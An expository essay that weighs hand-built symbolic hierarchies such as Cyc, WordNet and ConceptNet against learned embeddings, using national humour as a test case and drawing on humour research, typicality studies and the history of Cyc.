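# Symbolic AI versus distributed representations: can hierarchies or embeddings capture concepts such as national humour?

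## Two ways of storing a concept, and the argument between them

Symbolic AI and distributed representations are two ways to store what an artificial intelligence program needs to know about the world. In symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, people write knowledge down as discrete tokens and explicit rules. In the distributed approach, which underlies today's language models, a network learns long lists of numbers from data, and each number helps store many things at once. Researchers have argued for decades over which approach can hold the ideas that people think with. National humour is a hard case for both, since most people have some notion of "British humour" but few could define it.

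### One concept, two ways to store it

A symbolic system represents the concept of a dog with a symbol, a discrete token such as DOG that the program manipulates by explicit rules. The token has no content of its own, so X417 would work just as well. Its content comes from statements that link it to other tokens, such as "a spaniel is a dog", "a dog is a mammal" and "dogs bark". An ontology is a formal list of concepts together with the relations and rules that connect them, and people usually build one by hand. Its is-a hierarchy orders concepts by class inclusion, as in "a spaniel is a dog".

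In a hierarchy, a class passes its properties down to its members and subclasses. This rule, called inheritance, means that a shared fact has to be written only once. If someone states that mammals are warm-blooded, the program can work out that Rex the spaniel is warm-blooded by climbing three links, from Rex to spaniel to dog to mammal, and it can print every step. Exceptions have to be added separately. For example, basenjis are dogs that hardly ever bark, so the builder has to add a note that stops them from inheriting barking.

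The alternative is to store the dog as a vector, an ordered list of numbers that marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. An embedding is a dense vector that a program has learned from data. *Sparse Decomposition of Summed Semantic Vectors*, a set of slides by Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and the University of Maryland, describes a typical set of word embeddings. The dictionary has up to 3 million words, and a program derives 300 numbers for each one from the few words on either side of it in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors.

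The usual measure of "similar" is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. With the invented vectors dog (4, 3, 0), wolf (3, 4, 0) and teapot (0, 1, 5), dog and wolf score 24/25, or 0.96, while dog and teapot score about 0.12. The score measures how alike two concepts are but does not record how they are related, for example that a dog is a mammal. It is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show that every spaniel is a dog but most dogs are not spaniels.

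Embeddings depend on an older idea about how a network's units, the simple elements that pass signals to one another, can represent concepts. The obvious scheme is one unit for each thing, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a local representation. It is easy to understand because the network's layout mirrors that of the knowledge. In a distributed representation, the network stores each concept as a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns, which lecture slides from the University of Toronto call a many-to-many relationship between concepts and neurons. Ten on-off units can hold ten concepts locally, one per unit, but they have 1,024 possible patterns.

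Patterns can also overlap, which produces what Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* describes as automatic generalisation. When training changes the network to record a new fact about one concept, it also changes the network's answers about concepts with similar patterns, so learning something new about dogs will shift its answers about wolves. Unlike inheritance, which passes a property down a link that somebody wrote, this generalisation depends on similarity, and it sometimes spreads a property to concepts that lack it.

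### From symbol systems to language models

In 1955–56, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote one of the first symbolic programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Twenty years later, Newell and Simon turned this practice into a general hypothesis in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols into expressions and runs processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. They hypothesised that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any such system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence.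 They presented this as an empirical claim and said that it could be false.

Their definition allows a symbol to designate anything, so a symbol's form has no bearing on its meaning. In an embedding, by contrast, the numbers are the meaning, or as much of it as the system has.

The symbolic approach then produced expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists in one field. MYCIN diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules and did considerably better than junior doctors. Such programs were useless outside their fields, and in 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc to fix this by writing down common sense by hand. Lenat (1995) gives an example of an entry: if you cut a table in half, neither half is a table. Textbooks leave out such facts because everybody knows them. Lenat wanted to collect a million more, and hoped the collection could serve as a standard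 ontology underneath the World Wide Web. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was still issuing releases in 2017.

Work on neuron-like units dates from the early days of AI and was revived in the 1980s under the name of connectionism, or parallel distributed processing. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton open *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing* by asking what makes people smarter than machines. They answer that people are neither quicker nor more precise, but are far better at tasks such as understanding language and retrieving "contextually appropriate information from memory". Context was therefore part of the connectionists' complaint from the start, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, partly agreed with them. Minsky wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical* that a rule that looks general in a toy domain gathers more and more exceptions as the domain widens. But Minsky also thought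 purely numerical networks "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well", and wanted researchers to stop looking for one best way to represent knowledge.

In the early 2000s Yoshua Bengio and others found ways to train networks with more layers, an approach they called deep learning. Plus' *Building meaning*, an introduction for general readers, attributes the advantage of deep learning to its ability to build good representations, the forms in which a machine stores concepts. According to Nautilus' *Last Words Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, the early gains in language came less from depth than from simpler distributed word representations, which descend directly from the connectionist idea. Those early word embeddings gave each word one fixed vector. Language models, which are networks that learn by predicting text, instead compute contextual embeddings, calculating a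 vector for each use of a word from the surrounding text. "Dry" therefore gets different vectors in "dry wit" and "dry towel".

### The argument, premise by premise

*The intersection between AIKR and COGAI*, an October 2022 exchange on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list about knowledge representation, contains a short version of the case against symbols. One participant wrote that words may look like symbols, but that "the closer you look at them, the fuzzier they are", because their meaning depends on context. The participant added that a network maps the word "dog" into a space of meanings without using symbols, and that reasoning can run in that space too. Applied to a concept like British humour, the argument has five premises.

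1. Concepts such as national humour have graded membership, depend on context, and are defined through one another.
2. A hand-built hierarchy stores fixed nodes, and a thing either belongs to a node or does not.
3. A hand-built hierarchy therefore misses what matters in such concepts.
4. Vectors learned from the way people use words keep it.
5. Such vectors support reasoning that nobody trained them to do.

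Premise 1 is about concepts themselves, regardless of the machine. Summers-Stay and colleagues give the example of a goldfish, which is not a very typical fish or a very typical pet, but is a very typical pet fish. A program that scored typicality for each class separately and then combined the scores would get this wrong. They also note that concepts change with context and are defined by their relations to other concepts, which themselves seem to depend on the first.

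The first three premises could all be true and the last two false. Showing that hierarchies fail at British humour does not show that embeddings succeed, and people who accept the criticism of symbols often do not accept premise 5. The slides that the goldfish example comes from criticise traditional symbolic representations as "not continuous enough" and current neural ones as "not composable enough", meaning that the neural ones do not combine reliably into larger structures. Piantadosi, Muller, Rule and colleagues (2024) defend vectors much more strongly in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*. They argue that vectors can do everything that human concepts require, including definitions and relations as well as similarities, and they cite recent language models as one reason for optimism. Fumagalli, Baratella and colleagues (2024) argue that the rival models of concepts in AI often rest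 on incompatible assumptions, and that researchers built each one to capture particular features and support particular operations. This is a reason for caution about the whole debate, because a hierarchy built for deduction and a vector built for similarity may each fail tests designed for the other without being a bad model.

### How strong is premise 3?

Saying that a hierarchy "misses what matters" can mean that no hierarchy could ever capture a concept like national humour, or that one could but building it would take too much work. People switch between these two very different claims.

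The claim that a hand-built hierarchy cannot capture a concept such as national humour is true of the plainest is-a hierarchy, almost by definition. If membership is yes or no, the hierarchy cannot represent one sitcom as a more central case of British humour than another. The claim is much harder to defend for symbolic systems in general. Newell and Simon point out that a physical symbol system is an instance of a universal machine, so it can carry out any computation that any machine can, including running a neural network. Even without running a neural network, an ontology can include numbers and contexts. Fuzzy logic, which Condren (2024), in *Humour as umbrella term*, describes as a way to loosen the binary rigidity of Boolean logic, lets a thing belong to a class to a degree. Cyc sorts its assertions into microtheories, bundles that hold together only within a stated context. A claim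 of impossibility therefore needs to specify which of these additions still count as a hand-built hierarchy.

Even if weights, contexts and exceptions could in principle capture a concept, there is still the objection that people are unlikely to finish writing them. Minsky's point about rules and exceptions supports this objection. *Using a Distributional Semantic Vector Space with a Knowledge Base for Reasoning* (Summers-Stay, Voss and Cassidy, 2016) makes a related complaint, that commonsense knowledge bases have been of limited use because they are inflexible and incomplete. The objection depends on the knowledge base being built by hand. If a machine could draft reliable assertions, building one would take less work, and the logic would not change.

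### What "without specific training" can mean

Premise 5 has a similar looseness, because "nobody trained them to reason" describes at least three kinds of system.

The oldest case is the word vector learned from co-occurrence, meaning which words appear near each other. The training involves no questions, answers or proofs, so any reasoning comes from arithmetic that someone applies afterwards. The best-known kind is offset arithmetic, which solves an analogy by adding and subtracting vectors, as in king − man + woman. Displacer, a 2016 system from Summers-Stay and colleagues, used vectors like these to answer questions that its knowledge base could not. It queried the knowledge base about related terms, then used the differences between vectors to carry the answers back to the original term. *Deductive and Analogical Reasoning on a Semantically Embedded Knowledge Graph* (Summers-Stay, 2017)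 describes chains of deduction in the vector space. The vectors were not trained for either task, and the reasoning also depended on a procedure that people designed and a store of explicit facts.

A general text-embedding model turns a whole sentence or passage into one vector. *Knowledge graphs or semantic vectors*, a discussion of the two approaches by the software company Primal, explains that search engines use such models to compare a query with documents. Here "without specific training" means applying the model to a new task, such as judging whether one statement follows from another, without adjusting it further. The model has already been trained extensively, usually to place related texts close together. Relatedness is a poor guide to logic, because closely related sentences can contradict each other, as "the joke worked" and "the joke did not work" do.

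A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Here the network itself produces the reasoning, in words, with no arithmetic added from outside. This is the most interesting reading of premise 5 but also the easiest to overstate, because the text a base model learns to predict contains many worked proofs, legal arguments and exam answers, even though none of its training is aimed at reasoning. Most language models that people use today have had further training, and some are reasoning-trained models, which were rewarded for correct answers to reasoning problems. Their successes show what networks can learn to do, but they are not evidence for premise 5.

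### National humour as a test case

Scholars of humour have described the difficulties of premise 1 without considering computers. Condren treats "humour" as an umbrella term, covering everything from banter to musical jokes, and explains why typical features make poor definitions. Travellers' tales, unreliable narrators and mock praise are typical of Menippean satire, an old and loosely defined literary form, yet all three occur in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, which is hard to see as Menippean satire.

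National humour is even harder to define. In an essay from around 2011 in the British magazine Prospect, people in the comedy business suggest candidates for the core of British humour: a fondness for failure, mockery of the powerful, sexual repression and fart jokes. The essay concludes that a word-cloud would better show these overlapping styles, which is close to arguing for graded membership. Context matters as well. *The Office* relied so heavily on signs of lower-middle-class life, including its setting in Slough, that American television had to remake it.

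National humours also take their meaning from one another. Rolfe (2022) argues in *The idea of national humour and Americanisation in Australia and Britain* that what people see as the essence of a nation's humour comes from contrasts with other nations. In 2014 the Danish ambassador in London told a newspaper that Danes and Britons share a taste for sarcasm, irony and understatement, unlike the French and the Germans, who take such things literally. These contrasts also change over time. In 1903 the Australian critic A. G. Stephens wrote that "there is no specific Australian humour", a view that few Australians would now accept.

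Some scholars whom Rolfe cites hold that national humour cannot be defined, but that does not make the concept empty. If it were empty, a hierarchy could hardly be faulted for failing to capture it. The Prospect essay concedes that talk of British humour involves some essentialism, but calls the existence of distinct national senses of humour common sense, because a joke needs an audience that shares the assumption it upsets. People talk about national humour, argue about borderline cases, and mostly understand each other. A system that captured the concept would have to do roughly the same.

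One of Rolfe's examples is a problem for both hierarchies and embeddings. An Australian government website describes the national humour as dry, anti-authoritarian, self-mocking and ironic. New Zealand's culture ministry describes New Zealand humour as laconic, dry, anti-authoritarian and self-mocking. John Clarke, a New Zealand-born comedian who spent most of his adult life in Australia, thought the claim to be laconic was "not very helpful", because people also make it about the Scots, the Russians and the ancient Greeks. A hierarchy that listed these properties under each nation would have two nearly identical nodes, and vectors learned from the same descriptions would probably be very close together.

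## What a hierarchy can say about national humour

Two widely used resources place humour in a hierarchy. WordNet, a database from Princeton University, groups English words into sets of synonyms and orders the sets by is-a links. ConceptNet is a network of everyday facts that combines WordNet with Wiktionary, statements from volunteers, and an open version of Cyc.

### What WordNet and ConceptNet record

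*Synonyms/Hypernyms (Ordered by Estimated Frequency) of noun humor*, a listing of WordNet's entry, separates six senses of the word. One is a message that can make people laugh, and its parent class is "message". Another is a trait, the ability to appreciate and express the humorous, which is classed under playfulness. The others include a mood and the bodily fluids of old medicine. Separating the message from the trait is useful because "British humour" can mean the jokes Britons make or a disposition they have. WordNet also divides the message sense into narrower terms, and the wordnet.dk entry *humor • humour • wit • witticism • wittiness* lists at least ten.

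ConceptNet combines several senses of humour in one entry. ConceptNet's *humor* lists humour as a type of body substance, a type of playfulness and a type of quality, and lists comicality as the only type of humour. Labels show which sense each link belongs to, but a program that ignored them and applied inheritance would classify British humour as a liquid. Inheritance can cause problems even within the right sense. ConceptNet's *playfulness* lists playfulness as a type of frivolity, so if satire were added as a type of humour, it would be classified as frivolity too. ConceptNet's *sense of humor* calls a sense of humour "a good trait" and lists living, laughing at a joke, making people laugh and expressing how funny something is as the four things that require one.

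None of these entries has a place for a nation, a comic device or an audience, but this is a weak criticism because their builders were covering the whole language and had no reason to describe sitcoms in detail. A fair test of premise 2, that a hand-built hierarchy stores fixed nodes and a thing is either in or out, needs an ontology built for national humour.

### A small ontology and four hard cases

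*The Ontology of Emotion* (Triezenberg, 2005) describes a method for building a hierarchy of concepts. The method comes from ontological semantics, a system that Sergei Nirenburg and Victor Raskin designed to turn text into a formal representation of its meaning. Each concept has an entry that lists its parents, its subclasses and its "slots", which hold its properties. A concept can have several parents and inherits the slots of all of them, but it must differ from them by adding or dropping a slot. Triezenberg gives the example of monotremes, which are mammals that lay eggs. The builder states once that mammals carry their young in a placenta, then removes that property from monotremes, which still inherit hair and milk.

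British humour can have an entry of the same kind. Chen and Dewaele (2021), in *We are not amused*, collect the features that writers on the subject usually name, including irony, understatement, self-deprecation and a deadpan manner. A minimal fragment might read:

- BRITISH-HUMOUR is a HUMOUR.
- Its typical devices are IRONY, UNDERSTATEMENT and SELF-DEPRECATION.
- Its typical delivery is DEADPAN.
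- Its country of origin is BRITAIN.
- Its typical audience is BRITON.
- BRITON is a PERSON who enjoys IRONY.

Inheritance passes these properties to every member of the class, but a separate rule must decide what belongs to it. An Australian joke shows how hard that rule is to write. In the 1986 film *Crocodile Dundee*, Paul Hogan looks at a thug's flick-knife, says "That's not a knife" and draws a much bigger one. An Australian government agency has cited the line as an example of the national sense of humour. If the fragment admits anything deadpan and understated, the line counts as British humour and inherits a British origin and audience. If the fragment admits only comedy made in Britain, it excludes the line, but then devices such as deadpan and understatement play no part in deciding what is British.

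The audience slot doesn't help identify national humour either. Davies (2017), in *The progress of Australian humour in Britain*, notes that *Hancock's Half Hour* and *Till Death Do Us Part*, both distinctively British, found their main overseas market in Australia. Even *Crocodile Dundee* is an ambiguous case, since its makers had American audiences in mind and, as Rolfe points out, the famous knife was a modified American Bowie.

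British slapstick causes the opposite problem. Mr Bean with a turkey stuck on his head is certainly British comedy, but in the fragment the scene inherits irony and understatement, which it does not have. The builder can remove these, as with the monotremes. But without the placenta, the platypus still shares hair and milk with other mammals. Once the builder removes the devices and the delivery from Mr Bean, almost nothing connects the scene to British humour except where it was made.

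A hierarchy can handle one Briton who dislikes irony by recording an exception, but there are many such people, and they are not scattered at random. The sociologist Sam Friedman asked 900 people at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe about 16 stand-up comedians and 16 television comedies, as he describes in *'Working' For Your Laughter* (Discover Society, 2013). Their tastes divided most strongly by "cultural capital", the knowledge and dispositions that middle-class parents tend to pass on. Some comedy appealed across the divide, including *Monty Python* and *Little Britain*, according to a British Sociological Association press release. People at a comedy festival are not a representative sample of the nation, but if tastes differ this much among them, "enjoys irony" is a poor default for 60 million Britons to inherit.

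The hardest case is a remark such as "you complete idiot", which is a joke among friends and an insult to a stranger. Filing the sentence under both BANTER and INSULT makes it inherit both an intention to amuse and an intention to hurt. Ontological semantics has a particular problem with such remarks because it turns each text into a meaning representation, and Triezenberg explains that the same text always produces the same representation unless the databases change. This helps with detecting tampering, one of the uses Triezenberg proposes, but it also means that the remark gets the same representation whether it is said to a friend or a stranger.

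The builder can get round this by classifying the occasion instead of the sentence, with slots for the speaker, the hearer and the relationship between them. Some societies have rules that would fit these slots. Chen and Dewaele mention that the Zaramu of East Africa may joke with the Sukuma but consider it rude to joke with the wrong person. The British have no comparable list, and hearers often guess wrongly. In a YouGov survey that Chen and Dewaele cite, 68% of British respondents understood "with the greatest respect" as "I think you are an idiot", while 49% of Americans took it to mean "I am listening to you". Professionals also misjudge their hearers. Audiences in several English-speaking countries had understood Dame Edna Everage's mock bigotry for decades, but according to *Dame Edna and 'the help'*, one of the character's jokes caused outrage in 2003.

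### What the repairs cost

The usual way to remove exceptions from a hierarchy is to split its classes, so that "British humour" is replaced by classes such as British slapstick of the 1970s for a family audience. Combining 20 nations, 4 periods, 5 kinds of audience and 6 comic devices gives 20 × 4 × 5 × 6 = 2,400 classes, before any exceptions are added. One more kind of audience adds another 480. If national humours are also defined by contrast with one another, 20 nations make 190 pairs to compare.

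The upper part of the hierarchy changes over time as well. According to Condren, English speakers began to treat satire as a type of humour only in the twentieth century, and the idea of a "sense of humour" dates from the mid-nineteenth century. The link "satire is a type of humour" therefore needs a date, and so does everything that satire inherits through it.

An ontology can describe jokes without listing all 2,400 combinations. Four slots on each joke, for nation, period, audience and device, need only 20 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 35 values, and the program can combine these as needed. Predicting something about a combination, such as whether a certain audience will laugh, would also take only 35 weights if the effects of the four factors simply added up. But if irony delights one audience in one period and annoys another, each combination needs its own entry and the count returns to 2,400.

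The pet goldfish example gives some reason to expect combinations of this kind. There is also too little data to fill the entries reliably. In *Humor styles across 28 countries*, Schermer, Rogoza and colleagues (2019) questioned 8,361 people, which would come to three or four per node. Cyc's microtheories and default rules are a less laborious way to limit where a statement applies, but somebody still has to make each judgement.

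### Theories of concepts behind the critique

Philosophers and psychologists had reasons to expect this trouble before anyone tried to put humour in a database. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in the *Philosophical Investigations* that the things a word covers need not share any one feature. Condren summarises the argument with Wittgenstein's comparison to a family photograph album, in which relatives look alike because they share a changing mixture of eyes, ears, noses and hair, although no single feature appears in every face. British humour fits this description well, since Mr Bean belongs to it despite lacking a feature common among other examples. Condren adds that some features count more than others, depending on the case. Eyes of two different colours, for example, are better evidence of kinship than brown hair.

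In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested the idea in experiments. People consistently rated some members of a category as better examples than others, such as a robin over a penguin for birds, and they recognised the better examples faster. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis then asked people to list the attributes of members of everyday categories such as fruit and furniture. The members rated most typical shared the most attributes with the rest of their category. On this account, a category has a central prototype, and its members lie nearer to it or further away.

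This strongly supports half of premise 1, but critics of hierarchies often read too much into it. A penguin is an untypical bird, but it is still completely a bird. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman showed in 1983 that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though "odd number" has an exact definition that both satisfy. Typicality ratings therefore cannot show that a concept lacks sharp boundaries.

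A similar confusion can arise with humour. Chen and Dewaele follow earlier work in treating appreciation as a matter of degree, but that doesn't show that membership in a national humour is graded, because a weak British joke is still British. Cases like *Crocodile Dundee* are better evidence of graded membership, because even well-informed people could reasonably disagree about which nation's humour a joke belongs to.

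The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter goes further and argues that concepts do not form a strict hierarchy at all. In his view, people sort things by analogy with things they already know, and an object can change category as purposes change, so that a drinking glass becomes a vase or a spider trap. Ontology builders can partly answer him by giving a concept several parents, which already breaks the simple tree. Triezenberg's CAT, for example, can sit under both MAMMAL and SACRED-ANIMAL. But an is-a hierarchy cannot contain a circle, because if every A is a B and every B is an A, the two classes are the same. Concepts that people define through one another need another kind of link, such as "contrasts with", which can run in a circle without making the concepts identical. Concepts do not inherit properties through such links, so the builder has to write other rules for using them.

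Condren's account of humour as an umbrella term suggests a different reply to the critics. Few generalisations hold for everything the term covers, and Condren thinks it is a mistake to treat the term as one more of the things it covers. The mistake resembles that of the tourist in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind*, who sees the colleges of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Someone who catalogues the sitcoms, sketches, banter and audiences, and then complains that the catalogue has missed British humour itself, may be making the same mistake. This reply works only if the catalogue also records how its contents are related, and the four cases show that those relations are the hard part to write.

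### Is national humour one concept?

Surveys give some idea of how much nations differ in humour. Schermer and colleagues used the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which scores people on four ways of using humour: to bond with others, to cheer themselves up, to mock others and to mock themselves. The participants came from 28 countries and were mostly young (average age 23). Nationality accounts for about 13% of the variation between people in bonding humour and about 9% in mocking humour, calculated from the means and standard deviations reported for each country. By comparison, men scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than women on mocking humour, a difference that accounts for a little under 4% of the variation.

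Even 13% is probably too high. Nearly two thirds of it comes from the low scores of three samples, Pakistan, Malaysia and Latvia, and in all three the questionnaire's four-part structure fitted the answers poorly. Without these samples, the share falls to between 4% and 5%. The scores also don't match the usual ideas of national character. Canadians scored about half a standard deviation above Americans on bonding humour, while Americans and Russians scored almost the same. The study had no British or Australian sample.

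Chen and Dewaele tested British humour more directly. They showed one-minute clips from two British sitcoms, *Yes, Prime Minister* and *Outnumbered*, to 128 British and 95 American native speakers of English, who rated how funny each clip was from 1 to 5. The British participants rated both clips funnier than the Americans did. The effect sizes, calculated from the test statistics, are about 0.23 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which researchers would normally call small. Eighteen of the Americans had lived in the United Kingdom, and their ratings did not differ reliably from those of the other Americans, but the group was small enough to hide a real difference. Recruitment spread through friends and colleagues, and most participants in both groups had at least one degree.

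Other comparisons find differences that a list of comic devices would miss. Martin and Sullivan (2013), in *Sense of humor across cultures*, found that British respondents had more negative attitudes towards humorous people than Australians did, and that Americans reported using humour in social situations more often than the British. The comedian Simon Pegg, cited by Chen and Dewaele, compares irony to a kettle that is always on for the British and a nice teapot that comes out occasionally for Americans. On that view, both nations use irony but the British use it more often, a difference that a slot called "typical device" does not record.

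Commercial surveys add little except more candidates for the funniest country. Chortle's *Sorry, Britain's not the funniest country* (2025) reports that a survey commissioned by the money transfer company Remitly ranked the Czechs ahead of the British. The researchers described Czech humour as "legendarily dry" and deadpan.

National humour could still be real despite the small effects, because the questionnaire measures how individuals use humour in daily life and has no questions about understatement or class comedy. A country could produce very distinctive sitcoms while its citizens joked with their friends much as people do elsewhere. "British humour" therefore covers at least two things, a body of comedy and a set of habits, and WordNet is right to separate humour as a message from humour as a trait. Once a builder makes that split, a Briton who dislikes irony is an exception only to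 an already weak rule about Britons, not to any claim about British comedy.

### What symbolic theories of jokes explain

The case for symbolic methods on humour is stronger when it starts with single jokes than with hierarchies of nations and audiences. In the 1980s Raskin proposed that a text is a joke if it fits, wholly or partly, two different "scripts" that are opposed to each other. A script is structured knowledge about a familiar situation. In Raskin's standard example, a hoarse patient whispers at the door to ask whether the doctor is at home, and the doctor's pretty young wife whispers back that he is not, and that the patient should come right in. The opening evokes the script for visiting a doctor. The reply makes no sense in that script, so the reader switches to the script for visiting a lover, which also explains the whisper.

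Salvatore Attardo and Raskin extended this in 1991 into the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which describes each joke by six parameters. A scene from *Yes, Prime Minister* that Chen and Dewaele used shows how the parameters work. The prime minister says he gave a clear, simple, straightforward and honest answer. His senior civil servant accepts every adjective except "honest", in a sentence too tangled for the prime minister to follow, and finally has to call the answer a lie.

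| Parameter | What it records | In the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Script opposition | The two clashing scripts | Honest answer and lie |
| Logical mechanism | How the joke joins them | Agreement that turns into an accusation |
| Situation | Setting and props | A private talk in government |
| Target | Who the joke is on | Politicians |
| Narrative strategy | The form it takes | Dialogue |
| Language | The wording | Official jargon, then a plain word |

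The theory ranks the parameters in this order and predicts that two jokes will seem more alike if they differ only in the lower ones. In 1993 Attardo, Raskin and the psychologist Willibald Ruch had people rate the similarity of variants of a joke, and the ratings largely followed the predicted order, except for the logical mechanism. Attardo (2025) reports in *How many stochastic parrots does it take to change a lightbulb?* that later computational work has supported other parts of the theory, including script opposition and the punch line's position at the end. The parameters also match what Chen and Dewaele's viewers noticed. When asked for other reasons why the scene was funny, both the British and the Americans most often mentioned political satire, which falls under target, and the contrast between long-winded and plain speech, which falls under language.

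The best argument for symbols in the humour example is that the analysis identifies the parts that make the scene work, so anybody can change one and see whether the joke survives. Attardo contrasts this with systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. If users find a system's jokes funny, that shows it succeeds, but Attardo says it does not explain how. Raskin's two projects also fit together, since an ontology can hold scripts, and Raskin and colleagues later rebuilt the theory of jokes on ontological semantics. The weakness is the amount of work required. Before a program can find the doctor joke by itself, somebody must enter what doctors do, what lovers do, and why both might whisper.

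The theory also covers less than its name suggests. Condren notes that conversational humour, which has no punch line and often no clear beginning, is hard for script theory to explain, and a theory of verbal humour can explain little of Mr Bean's comedy. More generally, Milner Davis and Hofmann's *Glossary of Humour Research Terms* concludes that theories of humour "remain partial and descriptive".

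None of the six parameters is a nation, an audience or a date, so the analysis of the *Yes, Prime Minister* scene is the same for every viewer. It cannot explain why British viewers rated the scene higher, or why some Americans who saw it just after a presidential election did not find a lying politician funny. Raskin and Attardo say the listener must cooperate by recognising an attempt to be funny and looking for the joke, but they take that cooperation for granted. Their theory has no rules for when people will cooperate, though that determines whether "you complete idiot" is a joke or an insult.

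## Why hand-built ontologies fail when meaning depends on context

The ontology for British humour in the previous section had only six lines, and a defender of symbolic AI could reply that a much larger store of knowledge would do better. Lenat's Cyc project spent four decades building one. The results of Cyc and similar projects are the best available test of premise 3, the claim that a hand-built hierarchy misses what matters in concepts like national humour.

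### No answer, or the wrong one

A knowledge base is a store of assertions that a program can search and reason over. Summers-Stay (2018), in *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, gives the example of a base that contains this fact:

causes(gasoline, fire_hazard)

A user who wants to know what gasoline tends to do might type:

has_tendency(gasoline, X)

The program searches for an assertion that begins with has_tendency and gasoline. It finds none, because the builder filed the fact under "causes". It then searches for a rule that derives has_tendency statements from other assertions. If nobody has written one, it returns nothing, because it treats "causes" and "has_tendency" as unrelated tokens. An English speaker could answer from the stored fact, since a thing that causes a fire hazard tends to burn.

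The builder can add a rule that links the two so that this question works. But 20 relations with overlapping meanings form 380 ordered pairs, any of which might need such a rule, and users will also phrase things in ways no builder expected. Researchers call this brittleness, meaning that the system works on the inputs its builders planned for and fails completely just outside them. According to Summers-Stay, early attempts to put everyday physics into logic had the same problem, and queries usually failed unless a researcher who knew the knowledge base well had designed them.

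An empty answer at least shows the user that something is wrong. Shirky (2003), in *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview*, describes a worse failure. Shirky was criticising the Semantic Web, a project to publish facts online in a form that programs could combine, and offered two assertions:

- Clay Shirky lives in Brooklyn.
- People who live in Brooklyn have Brooklyn accents.

A program given the statements "Shirky lives in Brooklyn" and "People who live in Brooklyn speak with a Brooklyn accent" will conclude that Shirky has a Brooklyn accent, which is false. Both statements are reasonable, but the second is a generalisation, and the program applies it to every resident. Changing it to "some people who live in Brooklyn" makes it true but useless, because nothing then follows about Shirky or anyone else. The wording doesn't show which generalisations are safe to use, either. Shirky points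 out that "People who live in France speak French" has the same form, and most listeners would accept it despite the many immigrants who speak no French.

### Why nobody can list all the exceptions

The rule about Brooklyn accents can be narrowed to people who live in Brooklyn, grew up there, and did not lose the accent later, but however many conditions it includes, someone can think of another. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called this the qualification problem. His example was a rowing boat, which will carry you across a river if it has oars, the oars are unbroken, the boat does not leak, and so on.

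Even rules that look certain have exceptions. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, consider the rule that every person has a biological mother who is a different and older person. The rule must fail somewhere, or there would already have been infinitely many people. They also note that exceptions can have their own exceptions: teachers mostly sit down at work, gym teachers don't, but a particular gym teacher might.

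Teasing is similar. An insult between friends is usually a joke, but not if one of them has just lost a job, unless both have lost their jobs and are laughing about it.

"A spaniel is a dog" needs no list of exceptions, because it describes how people classify animals, not what any animal will do. The rules that do need exceptions are mostly about behaviour, and a concept like national humour depends heavily on how people behave.

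### What Cyc achieved

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat describes a 1984 meeting at Stanford where half a dozen leading researchers estimated how many rules common sense would take. One worked from the rate at which people store long-term memories, another from the size of a fluent speaker's vocabulary, and a third from a short encyclopaedia article about grebes, a kind of waterbird. All of them arrived at about a million. Lenat said the true figure was in the tens of millions.

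Lenat and Marcus estimate that Cyc's hand-written knowledge base took 2,000 person-years to build. Liu's *Cyc*, a highly critical history of the project, gives totals of 30 million rules and $200 million. Together, these figures average about $7 and eight minutes of work per rule.

Much of the work was reading ordinary text and writing down what its author had left out. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a horse being led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that the wet head is the horse's, so the team would record that horses have heads and barns do not. Someone would then widen the first fact to "animals have heads", using software that helped find the most general version that was still normally true.

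Cyc could draw conclusions that nobody had entered. Legg and Sarjant's paper *Bill Gates is not a Parking Meter* is named after one of them. Cyc's hierarchy places Bill Gates among living things and parking meters among artefacts, and one assertion declares these two classes disjoint, meaning that nothing belongs to both, so the conclusion follows by inheritance. Cyc had only a few thousand assertions of this kind, but each one rules out a huge number of combinations lower down the hierarchy.

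These assertions also caught mistakes. When Legg and Sarjant used a program to add facts from Wikipedia to Cyc, Cyc rejected about 4,300 of them, or 3%, and an inspection suggested that 96% of the rejections were right. One rejected assertion classed Callum Roberts, a researcher, as a piece of research. A measure of word relatedness would not have caught this error, because "researcher" and "research" are closely related. This is good evidence that explicit classes are useful in a practical task.

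Cyc's hierarchy worked, but its early rules about people, the part closest to what is needed to represent humour, did much less well. Legg and Sarjant cite a rule that people who risk injury for fun are adventurous. Reasoning with such rules was so complex that Cyc almost never used them, and when it did, they tended to get in the way.

Cycorp responded by building faster reasoning methods. By 2023 Cyc had more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each for one type of problem. Lenat and Marcus write that these reasoners together often produced arguments of a hundred steps within seconds. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, which in principle could apply to any problem. More than a million queries in a row reached it and timed out, so the team switched it off around 2013. The remaining reasoners depended on people having anticipated the type of problem.

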